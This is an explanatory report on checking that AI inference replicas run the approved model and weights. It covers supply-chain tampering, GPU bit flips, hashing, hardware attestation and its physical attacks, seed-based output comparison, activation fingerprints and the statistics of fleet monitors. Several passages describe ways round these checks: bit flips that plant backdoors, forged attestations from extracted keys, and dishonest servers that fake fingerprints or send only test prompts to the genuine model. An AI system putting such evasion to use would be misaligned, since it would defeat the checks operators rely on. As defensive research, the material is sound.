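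According to an automatically generated summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), the attack reached more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The summary does not include how many of them lost anything. The package was available for under three hours, but it could make the same change to every machine that installed it. Machines that stayed on an older version were unaffected. Someone with an operator's stolen cloud credentials may also be able to tamper in other ways, such as by replacing the operator's weights or prompts.

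### Flipped bits in GPU memory

An attacker can also damage weights after a replica has loaded them. Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips that lets a program flip bits in memory it has no permission to change. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it for the first time on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 workstation GPU. The attack produced only eight flips in the part of the memory tested, but a single flip was enough to cut accuracy by between 56% and 80% across five image-recognition models.

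One bit can do so much damage because each weight was stored in 16 bits, five of which form an exponent that sets the number's scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a small weight multiplies it by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655, which then dominates the other values in the calculation.

A replica damaged this badly will fail even a short quality test. But Lin and his co-authors cite earlier research in which bit flips planted *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that only chosen inputs trigger. A short test would probably miss a backdoor. The demonstration required the attacker to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, with error correction switched off. An operator whose chips run only its own engine is therefore much less exposed than a cloud service that lets customers share a GPU.

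NVIDIA's remedy in 2025 was to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. Newer Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC built into their memory chips use it automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. On the workstation cards, ECC uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%.

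ECC stopped the known attacks for about a year, until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported an attack that produced far more bit flips on four NVIDIA workstation GPU models. The sampled memory had 387 double flips, which ECC can detect but not repair, and two triple flips, which it can "correct" to a wrong value without raising an error. With ECC on, the attack could crash an A6000 about once an hour and also take full control of the host computer. It failed on the newer GPUs tested and on those with HBM, the stacked memory used in data-centre chips.

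According to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC, isolation of the host's memory from the GPU, data-centre hardware for sensitive work, tighter rules on sharing, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. Monitoring helps because an attack usually causes many correctable errors before it succeeds. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. The GPU also retires damaged rows of memory only after it detects errors, so an undetected triple bit flip doesn't trigger a retirement that could alert operators.

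### Hashing the weights

The basic check for altered files is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. Changing any one of the 1.12 trillion bits in a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. An operator can record the digest when it approves a model, recompute it whenever a replica loads the weights, and refuse to start the replica if the two differ. At 2 gigabytes per second, reading the model above to recompute its digest takes 70 seconds.

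The comparison covers the file at the moment the machine reads it. A bit that flips in GPU memory an hour later leaves the file and its digest unchanged. Some engines quantize the weights while loading them, so the numbers in memory differ from those in the file. Hashing the converted weights as well would cover that step, provided the conversion always gives exactly the same result.

An attacker who controls the software that computes the digest can make it report the approved value without reading the file. The operator therefore needs evidence from a part of the machine that the attacker's software cannot change.

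### How attestation works

*Attestation* provides this evidence by building the check into the hardware. Designs vary, but a typical one has four steps.

1. **Measuring.** When the machine starts, code built into the hardware hashes the first piece of software before running it. That software hashes the next piece, and so on. A security chip combines the digests into one running value, the *measurement*. If $d_k$ is the digest of the $k$-th piece, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings, the chip computes $m_k = H(m_{k-1} \,\|\, d_k)$. Malicious software that loads later can add to the measurement but cannot restore an earlier value, because that would require running the hash function backwards.
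2. **Signing.** A verifier, which may be a central server or a customer's device, sends a new random number. The security chip signs the measurement and the random number with a private key that should never leave the hardware. The random number prevents a tampered machine from reusing an old statement.
3. **Comparing.** The verifier checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate for the key and a list of revoked certificates. It then compares the measurement with the values that the operator has approved.
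4. **Releasing secrets.** If everything matches, the verifier gives the machine a secret that it needs for its work, such as the key that decrypts the weights or the customers' requests.

The last step withholds the key from any replica that fails the comparison, so that replica can't serve anyone. Even a simple probe can then find it, because it has stopped.

The measurement describes only what the machine loaded, so something else must prevent later changes. *Confidential computing* uses the processor to encrypt a virtual machine's memory and isolate it from the host's software, so even a host administrator cannot easily read or alter it.

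Attestation can also raise false alarms. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements that attestation checks. Older drivers did not recognise this change, so healthy GPUs failed attestation until operators updated the driver. An operator that treated every failure as tampering would have removed healthy machines from service.

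### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation for AI inference since 2024. Its phones and computers run small models themselves and send harder requests to Apple's servers, which *Private Cloud Compute* describes. The system's main purpose is privacy, which requires keeping altered software off the servers because it could leak the data.

Each server uses the same security hardware as an iPhone and runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server. Nobody can add to the approved code while the server is running. The model files have the same integrity protection as the code. Apple also left out remote login and debugging tools, which administrators normally use to repair servers and which an intruder could use to alter them.

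The customer's device verifies the servers. Apple publishes measurements of all the servers' code in a public log that allows additions but no undetected removals. Before sending a request, the device checks the servers' attestations against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers with measurements listed in the log can read it.

Apple also makes it hard to route a particular person's requests to a tampered server. A relay run by an outside company hides the device's IP address, and the load balancer proposes a group of servers without knowing who is asking. The device then encrypts its request so that only those servers can decrypt it. An attacker who has compromised one server can therefore read a small share of requests but cannot choose whose.

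Google's similar service, described in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), divides the checking differently. The servers attest to one another, and Google's internal systems give a secret key to those that pass. A customer's device accepts any server that can prove it controls the key, so the device relies on Google to have checked the servers correctly. Google publishes digests of its server programs, but at launch it was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

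Outsiders can examine more of Apple's system, though not all of it. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) note that Apple publishes only part of the source code and that researchers cannot rebuild the published programs from it. The team also altered the access tokens on their own devices. The published code includes a check of one token's signature, but the servers accepted that token after the team overwrote its signature with zeros. The direct harm was small, because an attacker would still have needed a second, valid token to use the service. But the experiment showed that the running service differed from the published code, which reading the code could not have shown.

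### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation shows that genuine hardware loaded software with an approved measurement, but that software can still have bugs. All three of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 arose in code or settings that the company had deployed itself, so even where the measurement covered them, the approved version would have been the buggy one. Attested systems also have security holes. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records a flaw in Apple's server software that could have let an attacker in a privileged network position obtain sensitive information. Apple later fixed it, but servers running the earlier release would have passed attestation. In August 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) warned of vulnerabilities in Triton, NVIDIA's widely used inference server.

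Anything outside the measurement can change without affecting the attestation result. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27*, a company blog post, reports that the flaw in Apple's system involved configuration files that attestation did not cover. A system prompt that arrives with each request is also outside the measurement unless the operator includes it. Attesting the weights and serving code would not have stopped the change to Grok.

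Attestation also does not show that the chip computes correctly. A GPU with silent data corruption can load the right program and weights and still multiply two numbers wrongly. Finding such a chip requires testing its arithmetic, for example by recomputing some of a replica's output on a trusted machine.

The approved weights may themselves be harmful, and a digest can't show this because it only identifies the file. If someone plants a backdoor during training, before the operator records the digest, every replica will load the backdoored weights and pass attestation.

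The value of a match also depends on who approves the software. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) cautions that attestation gives Apple's users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. An operator that checks its own fleet has a similar problem, because an employee who can approve software can approve a tampered version. A public log keeps a record of the approval that the employee cannot delete unnoticed, but it doesn't prevent the approval.

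### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Attestation also depends on the signing key staying inside the hardware. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that use a device attached to the connection between a server's processor and its memory. All three require physical access to the server. SecurityWeek reports that the TEE.fail device costs less than $1,000 in ordinary parts. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with older DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail works with DDR5, so it affects the latest confidential computing products from Intel and AMD. It also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on those products.

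An attacker who extracts a signing key can forge attestations as well as read data. TEE.fail describes an automated program that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. A verifier that checks one of these finds a valid signature and an approved measurement, whatever the machine is running.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position that its products do not defend against physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same view and says AMD plans no mitigation. The researchers recommend software countermeasures, though these are likely to be expensive. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

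Intel revoked the credentials behind the researchers' fake attestations in November 2025, but a verifier keeps accepting them until it downloads the new revocation list. Intel also has to know about a theft before it can revoke the credentials, so revocation doesn't protect against someone who extracts a key and keeps the theft secret.

The risk to an AI operator is greatest where other people control the building. Apple faced this problem when it extended its system to Google's data centres, with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent ledger of every machine in that fleet, which should make it harder to pass off an unknown computer as one of Apple's servers. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple also requires attestation to rest on at least two hardware roots of trust from independent vendors, so a stolen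 Intel key alone is not enough to forge the attestation. How much this helps depends on how hard it is for someone who has already opened the server to steal the second key.

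## Comparing a replica's output with a trusted reference

An operator can check whether a replica computed an answer correctly by running the same request on a reference implementation and comparing the results. The comparison needs no graded questions, so it works on ordinary traffic, and it can expose bugs and failing chips that attestation doesn't cover. Healthy machines often produce slightly different numbers, so treating every difference as a fault would constantly flag healthy replicas in a large fleet.

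### Why healthy replicas disagree

Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

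Most of the numbers a language model computes are sums of many products, and a GPU divides each sum among parts of the chip that work in parallel. The *kernel*, the small program that carries out the operation, determines how the sum is divided. The engine's software picks the kernel to suit the chip and the size of the *batch*, the group of requests the replica processes together. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the replica at that moment, so running the same prompt again can change the order of the additions.

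In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a measurement of the effect. The company sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The main cause of this variation is the changing batch size. Many engineers had blamed GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that this order normally has no effect on a language model's calculation, and that repeating exactly the same batch gives exactly the same bits.

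The company wrote *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. The developers of the SGLang engine soon adopted the approach, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

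These kernels don't solve the problem for a fleet with several kinds of chip, because GPU generations differ in how their circuits group and round additions. For this reason, *BlockLock* (2026), a system for reproducible inference, guarantees identical results only within one GPU architecture. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues ran three small models at temperature zero on NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100 chips in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). The models produced different text on at least one pair of chips for between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test.

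Near-ties between tokens explain why the figures are so high. At about 1% of positions, the top two logits were within 0.1 of each other, and changing the chip typically shifted the gap by about 0.06. If this shift reverses their order at only 0.3% of positions, a 300-token answer has a 59% chance of containing at least one changed token.

Cooper and colleagues then wrote kernels that fix the order of additions in the large matrix multiplications on all three chips. Differences disappeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one problem still diverged because of the attention step, whose kernels the team had not replaced. The new kernels, however, cannot use tensor cores, the GPU's fastest units for matrix arithmetic.

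The team also found that differences in the prompt, not just in arithmetic, can make outputs diverge. One model's prompt template inserts the current date, and when a set of runs continued past midnight, the date change alone caused outputs to diverge on up to 37.6% of problems. The reference therefore needs exactly the prompt that the replica should have received, including the date.

Operators can also leave the kernels unchanged and record whatever determines the order of operations. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that unmodified engines give identical bits on different cards if the chip type, the weights, the way the model is split across chips, the software versions and the batch size all match. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per pass through the model. The exceptions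 were a few kernels for quantized models, whose results depend on the order in which operations finish.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU types, so the verifier does not need the same chip as the replica. So far it has reproduced one small model, and it does not yet cover *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each token uses only part of the network. Exact recomputation is especially attractive for finding defective chips because it could expose errors small enough to be mistaken for rounding differences.

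### Token-DiFR

An operator with mixed hardware and no such records needs a comparison that tolerates rounding differences. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) proposed two in *DiFR*, short for "divergence from reference". One of them, Token-DiFR, uses only the answer's text and the replica's sampling seed.

Many engines, including vLLM, draw each token by the *Gumbel-max trick*. For every token $i$ in the vocabulary, the engine draws a random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below $x$ is $e^{-e^{-x}}$. It multiplies this noise by the temperature $T$, adds it to the logit $z_i$, and outputs the token with the highest total, $z_i + T g_i$. Each token then wins exactly as often as its ordinary sampling probability requires. To see this, write $a_i = z_i/T$ and add up, over every value $x$, the chance that token $i$ scores $x$ and all the others score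 less:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(x-a_i)}\,e^{-e^{-(x-a_i)}} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-e^{-(x-a_j)}}\,dx = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{a_i - x}\, e^{-e^{-x}\sum_j e^{a_j}}\,dx = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

The noise comes from the seed, so a reference with the same seed and the same sampling code adds exactly the same noise. If both machines are healthy, they can disagree about the winner only because of small differences in their logits. The check has four steps:

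1. The replica answers a request, and the operator keeps the prompt, the answer and the seed.
2. The reference processes the prompt and the finished answer together, which gives its logits at every position. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer, because the reference can handle many tokens in parallel. At each position it continues from the replica's own text, so one changed token does not spoil the comparison of later ones.
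3. At each position, the verifier adds the noise and finds the reference's preferred token $r$. If the replica's token was $t$, the score is the gap between their totals, $\delta = (z_r + T g_r) - (z_t + T g_t)$.
4. The verifier limits each score to a maximum, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold taken from healthy replicas.

Here is one position with invented numbers and a temperature of 1:

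| Token | Reference logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| stream | 4.6 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| bank | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

The reference produces "river". If the replica also produced "river", the score is 0. A healthy replica with slightly different rounding might have had logits of 4.94 for "river" and 4.66 for "stream". Its totals would be 5.14 and 5.16, so it would produce "stream" and score 0.1. A replica that produced "bank" would score 2.3, far more than rounding could cause. Without the seed, the verifier would have only the probabilities, 39% for "stream" and 3% for "bank", so either one could be an ordinary random sample.

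Step 4 sets a maximum score because engines discard improbable tokens before the draw. If the reference discarded a token that the replica produced, the gap is infinite. Healthy replicas occasionally produce such a token when it is close to the cut-off, and a single infinite score would make the average infinite. Suppose 97 of 100 tokens match and the other three score 0.1, 2.3 and infinity. With a maximum of 5, the average is 0.074. In some experiments, a well-chosen maximum reduced the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

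### How many tokens the test needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B) in nine configurations each. One was the reference, which ran vLLM on an H200 GPU. Four others were correct but used a different GPU, split the model across four chips or ran on Hugging Face's software. The remaining four each had one fault: weights quantized to 4 bits, a KV cache quantized to 8 bits, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. Each configuration generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. The paper reports about a million tokens per configuration, but the counts in its tables range from about 380,000 to 810,000, presumably because many answers ended early.

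The team then drew random batches of tokens, averaged the scores in each batch and measured how well the averages separated faulty configurations from correct ones. The table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model and the hardest of the three. The restricted columns give the AUC on the same scale, using only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1%.

| Tokens averaged | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, restricted | 8-bit KV cache | 8-bit KV cache, restricted |
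|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper's main result is that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999. The restricted columns matter more to the operator of a large fleet. In those columns, detecting 4-bit quantization takes closer to 1,000 tokens, and detecting the 8-bit cache takes up to 10,000, or 1,000 to 5,000 on the two smaller models. Real tests may need somewhat more, because the experiment drew tokens from across the data, while 300 tokens from a single answer share a topic and style and probably carry less information.

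Detecting subtle faults takes so many tokens because a faulty replica usually produces the same token the reference would. With the 8-bit cache, 96% of the tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B matched the reference's choice and scored zero.

Correct replicas of that model on A100 GPUs matched 97% of the time. Their average score was 0.02, the same to two decimal places as with the faulty 8-bit cache. However, they produced tokens that the reference had discarded 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.40% with the faulty cache.

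When the team pooled correct replicas from different GPU set-ups into one baseline, even 10,000 tokens were not enough to detect the wrong temperature on this model at low false alarm rates. The same was true of a simulated bug that chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time, though averaging only the very largest scores made this bug detectable in the pooled setting. When replica and reference had the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault.

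The Hugging Face configuration was supposed to be correct, but its average score on Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.06, higher than the 0.05 for 4-bit quantization. Karvonen and colleagues judged that score too high to accept as noise and left the configuration out of the main baseline for that model. Their choice is reasonable, but it affects the results, and every operator has to decide similarly which differences to tolerate before setting a threshold.

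The team also tried the method on five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They sampled at temperature zero, which needs no seed, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each company. Groq and SiliconFlow had scores consistent with the precision they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that a service differs from the reference, but someone still has to check whether the difference is harmful.

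An operator can run Token-DiFR on its own fleet because it has the weights, the sampling code and the seeds. Outsiders can use it only on open-weight models and are mostly limited to temperature zero. A dishonest provider could therefore run the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. The experiments left out speculative decoding, which many engines use for speed. Checking it would require the server to record how it arrived at each token, for example whether it accepted the draft method's proposal or drew a replacement.

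### Fingerprints of the activations

A model's *activations* are the intermediate numbers it uses to compute the logits. Comparing activations can catch faults that comparing tokens would miss, because a fault can change the activations without changing the token. But a single layer may have 4,096 activations per token, which take up about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each.

Activation-DiFR compresses the replica's activations. The replica and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same matrix $P$, which has one column for each of the $D$ activations and a much smaller number of rows, $k$. The rows are random perpendicular directions. The replica multiplies its activations $a$ by $P$ and sends the result, $Pa$, which might be eight numbers instead of 4,096. The reference computes its own activations $\hat{a}$ from the same text, and the score is the distance $\lVert Pa - P\hat{a} \rVert$.

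Projecting activations onto random directions preserves relative distances fairly well. The projection multiplies the squared length of any fixed difference by $k/D$ on average, whether rounding or a fault caused it. If a fault moves the activations ten times as far as rounding does, the difference it causes is still about ten times as large after projection. A smaller $k$ makes each measurement noisier, so the verifier has to average over more tokens.

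On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999, and 16 tokens were enough for the 8-bit cache. The replica and the reference don't need the same sampling seed.

But a fingerprint shows only that the model produces these activations when given this text, not that it wrote the text. A dishonest replica could write an answer with a model that needs less compute, run the proper model over the finished text and send fingerprints that match perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would save nothing, because the replica still has to run the proper model. By their figures, however, processing finished text is three to five times as fast as generating it, so some of the saving would remain.

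Activation fingerprints also miss accidental sampling faults. Anthropic's 2025 top-k bug could drop the most probable token after the model had computed its activations, so the fingerprints would have looked normal. Token-DiFR would have given many of the resulting tokens high scores. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the two methods when an operator needs the highest confidence.

### Other ways to check the output

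*Cross-entropy* is simpler than Token-DiFR and needs no seed. The verifier takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference assigned to each of the replica's tokens, and averages the results. In the example above, "stream" would score 0.94 and "bank" 3.5. Cross-entropy needs about five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantization. It detected the wrong temperature on pooled hardware, because a higher temperature directly raises the share of improbable tokens. But it is easy to fool, because quantization to 4 bits raises the average and a lower temperature reduces it. Karvonen and colleagues hid the quantization of two models by lowering the temperature to 0.89. Cross-entropy then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

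TOPLOC, an earlier fingerprint method, has the replica send the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. Like Activation-DiFR, it cannot check the sampling. The hardest case in the experiments was detecting an 8-bit cache on an A100 with an H200 as the reference. To reach an AUC of 0.999 in that case, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR needed 7.25. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, credits TOPLOC with detecting changes in precision. Karvonen and colleagues found that its standard threshold, which is the same for every model, misses small changes such as quantization. Both findings can be true if the threshold suits some models better than others.

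*Model equality testing* needs only text. The verifier collects one set of answers from the service and another from the reference, and measures how similar answers are within each set and between the two. If $k(x,y)$ is the similarity of two answers, the test statistic is

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ come from the service and $y$ and $y'$ from the reference. It is close to zero when both sets come from the same model. According to *From Models to Services*, a version with about ten answers per prompt had a median power of 77.4% across a range of changes, which means that in the median case it missed the change 22.6% of the time. A customer of a closed model has no reference weights, so the test can only reveal that the service has changed since an earlier sample.

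How well detection works from text alone also depends on the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier detected quantization of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the same classifier's AUC was 0.45 to 0.53, which is no better than guessing.

Recognisable test prompts also weaken this kind of check. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from a few hundred tokens of output, considers the possibility that a provider could send published test prompts to the genuine model. An operator checking its own fleet can avoid this by waiting until a replica has answered ordinary requests before choosing which ones to examine.

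*Zero-knowledge proofs* offer the strongest guarantee. The provider attaches a mathematical proof that it ran a particular calculation with particular weights, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. But generating the proofs is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a time of 803 seconds for a system called zkLLM to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

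Researchers have proposed several ways around this. *NanoZK* (2026) builds the proof layer by layer and aims to expose providers that substitute a cheaper model or quietly lower its precision. *IMMACULATE* (2026) applies verifiable computation only to a random selection of requests. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the server commits to its activations so that it cannot change them later, then reveals and proves only those the verifier requests. On LLaMA 2, this added 0.97% to the server's time, and checking, which needed no GPU, took 0.12% of the inference time. But the verifier examines only selected layers, so a wrong answer can still get through.

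| Check | What the verifier needs | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, sampling code and seed | One reference pass over the text | Small changes when the hardware is mixed |
| Activation-DiFR or TOPLOC | Weights, and fingerprints from the replica | One reference pass, and up to tens of bytes per token | Faults in sampling |
| Cross-entropy | Weights | One reference pass, over more tokens | Changes that a different temperature offsets |
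| Model equality testing | Answers from both sides | Several answers per prompt | Subtle changes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof from the provider | Minutes of computing per token | Anything outside the proved calculation |

Proofs are most useful when the customer does not trust the provider and cannot access the weights. An operator checking its own replicas already has the weights, so it can get most of the benefit from a reference pass with far less computation.

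### Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 model, and many other companies serve it. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares their versions with Moonshot's own service. It concentrates on tool calls, which are the model's requests to other programs, for example to run a search. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, an adaptation of the test, sends 2,000 of Moonshot's prompts to a vendor. It measures whether the tool calls have a valid format and how closely the vendor's version agrees with the official one about when to call a tool. Suppose the official service calls a tool on 1,000 prompts and the vendor's version on 900, and 800 prompts are common to both. The F1 score, which measures this agreement, is $2 \times 800 / (1{,}000 + 900)$, or 84%.

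Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached a similarity of only 61% to 72% in 2025. 100% is the wrong standard for these scores, because Moonshot apparently does not expect even two official versions to agree completely. Its November 2025 results for a later model, K2 Thinking, tested at temperature 1, list a similarity of "73% or more" for Moonshot's own Turbo service.

A low score does not imply dishonesty either. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who tried to reproduce the official results by running Moonshot's published weights on vLLM. The official service had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests without a format error. The engineer's first attempt did so badly that the post calls it "broken", although nobody had tried to cut costs or tamper with anything.

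Moonshot AI has since broadened the test. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists image questions, coding tasks and mathematics problems with long answers, which reveal cache bugs and quantization losses that short tests miss. The company also plans a public leaderboard.

These tests work on any vendor because they need no seeds or activations. But they score a whole service, so they would not reveal one bad replica among 150.

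### Testing 10,000 replicas

Checking each of 10,000 replicas with 5,000 tokens, which is enough to detect most of the faults in the Token-DiFR experiments, would take 50 million tokens per round. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. At $3 per million, the answers would cost $150, or nothing extra if the operator uses answers that customers have already received. The reference pass costs perhaps a third to a fifth as much, or $30 to $50. Even daily rounds would be a small expense for a fleet of that size.

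Investigating the flagged replicas could take far more work than comparing their outputs with the reference. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a fleet of 10,000 healthy replicas produces about 100 false flags per round.

Repeating the test helps if the false flags come from random noise. With fresh tokens, each of the 100 healthy replicas has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold again, so about one remains flagged after the second test and probably none after the third. A bad replica that the test detects reliably stays flagged.

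A lasting hardware difference behaves like a fault instead. A replica's average score over $n$ tokens is roughly

$$f + h + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is the effect of any fault, $h$ is the lasting effect of its hardware and software, $\sigma$ is the spread of the individual scores and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. More tokens reduce the last term but leave $h$ unchanged.

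The correct A100 replicas of Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, scored 0.02 on average with a spread of 0.25, while those on the same H200 hardware as the reference averaged close to zero. If the threshold is 0.01, a healthy A100 replica fails about 76% of 300-token tests and 99.8% of 5,000-token tests, so longer tests make the false alarm more certain. If all 100 flags come from replicas like this, the operator will see the same 100 in every round.

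The remedy is to use a separate reference or threshold for each type of hardware. But if every machine of one type has the same fault, a threshold based on those machines will not flag it. OpenAI's older hardware, which seemed slightly weaker in the Codex investigation, could have passed such a test. The operator should therefore run a separate quality test on the machines used to set each threshold, and verify the reference just as carefully, because an error in it affects every checker that relies on it.

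Random sampling also has trouble detecting a change that only rare requests trigger, such as those that contain an attacker's secret phrase. A sample of 5,000 tokens contains only ten answers if answers average 500 tokens. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 samples give a 96% chance of finding a change that affects one record in 1,000. That assumes the change affects one in 1,000 records across the whole service. If only one replica in 10,000 has the change, the share falls to one in ten million, and 3,200 samples from the whole fleet have a 0.03% chance of including an affected answer. Even if the operator samples only that replica, it needs about 3,000 answers, or 1.5 million tokens, for a 95% chance of including an affected one.

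The operator can improve the chance of detection by deliberately choosing some of the answers to check, such as those that customers complained about. If a hidden trigger replaced most of an answer, comparing that one answer with the reference could expose it. This works only if the operator gives the reference the customer's original request and the approved system prompt. If someone altered the prompt before it reached the replica and the operator replays the altered version, the reference will produce the same bad answer and the replica will pass.

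## What a single monitor can and cannot establish

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 replicas, ten of them bad, and one monitor tests each replica once. If the monitor misses 20% of bad replicas and flags 5% of good ones, then on average it flags 8 of the ten bad replicas and about 500 of the 9,990 good ones, so fewer than 2% of the replicas it flags are bad. The same is true of any check with these error rates, whether it is Token-DiFR, a set of graded questions or something else.

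The alarm itself is fairly strong evidence. A bad replica is 16 times as likely as a good one to set it off, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a replica is bad by 16:

$$\frac{10}{9{,}990} \times \frac{0.80}{0.05} \approx 0.016.$$

The odds that a replica is bad start at about 1 to 1,000, so after an alarm they are still only about 1 to 62. Two of the roughly 9,490 replicas that pass are bad, or about one in 4,750.

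A single test of this quality is useful for choosing which replicas to test further, but it is a poor basis for deciding which to remove. Giving the 508 flagged replicas a longer, more reliable test takes about 5% of the work of testing the whole fleet that way, and can still find 8 of the 10 bad replicas. If the operator instead removes every flagged replica from service, it loses about 62 good ones for each bad one.

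### Moving the threshold

The operator can set the monitor to raise an alarm only at more suspicious scores. How much this helps depends on how far apart the scores of good and bad replicas are. The table assumes that both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the distance between their means produces the error rates above.

| False alarm rate | Miss rate | Bad replicas found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
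|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 9.5 | 1,998 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 20% | 8.0 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 44% | 5.6 | 100 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 73% | 2.7 | 10 | 21% |
| 0.01% | 89% | 1.1 | 1 | 52% |

When the false alarm rate is low enough that half of the alarms are right, the monitor misses nearly nine of the ten bad replicas. The best row depends on how much harm each kind of error does. At a false alarm rate of 5%, removing every flagged replica is worthwhile only if leaving a bad replica in service does more than 62 times as much harm as removing a good one. That could be true of a replica that leaks customers' data, but it is unlikely for one that is slightly worse at legal questions.

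### Testing again

More evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once. Suppose the monitor tests every replica in five separate rounds and the operator acts only on replicas that fail at least three. If errors in different rounds are independent, this rule catches 94% of the bad replicas and flags 0.12% of the good ones. That is about 9 bad replicas and 12 good ones, so 45% of the flags are correct. Requiring three failures in a row produces about one false alarm but finds only half of the bad replicas.

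The rule for combining rounds matters as much as the number of rounds. If a single failure is enough to remove a replica, 64% of the good replicas will have been flagged at least once after 20 rounds.

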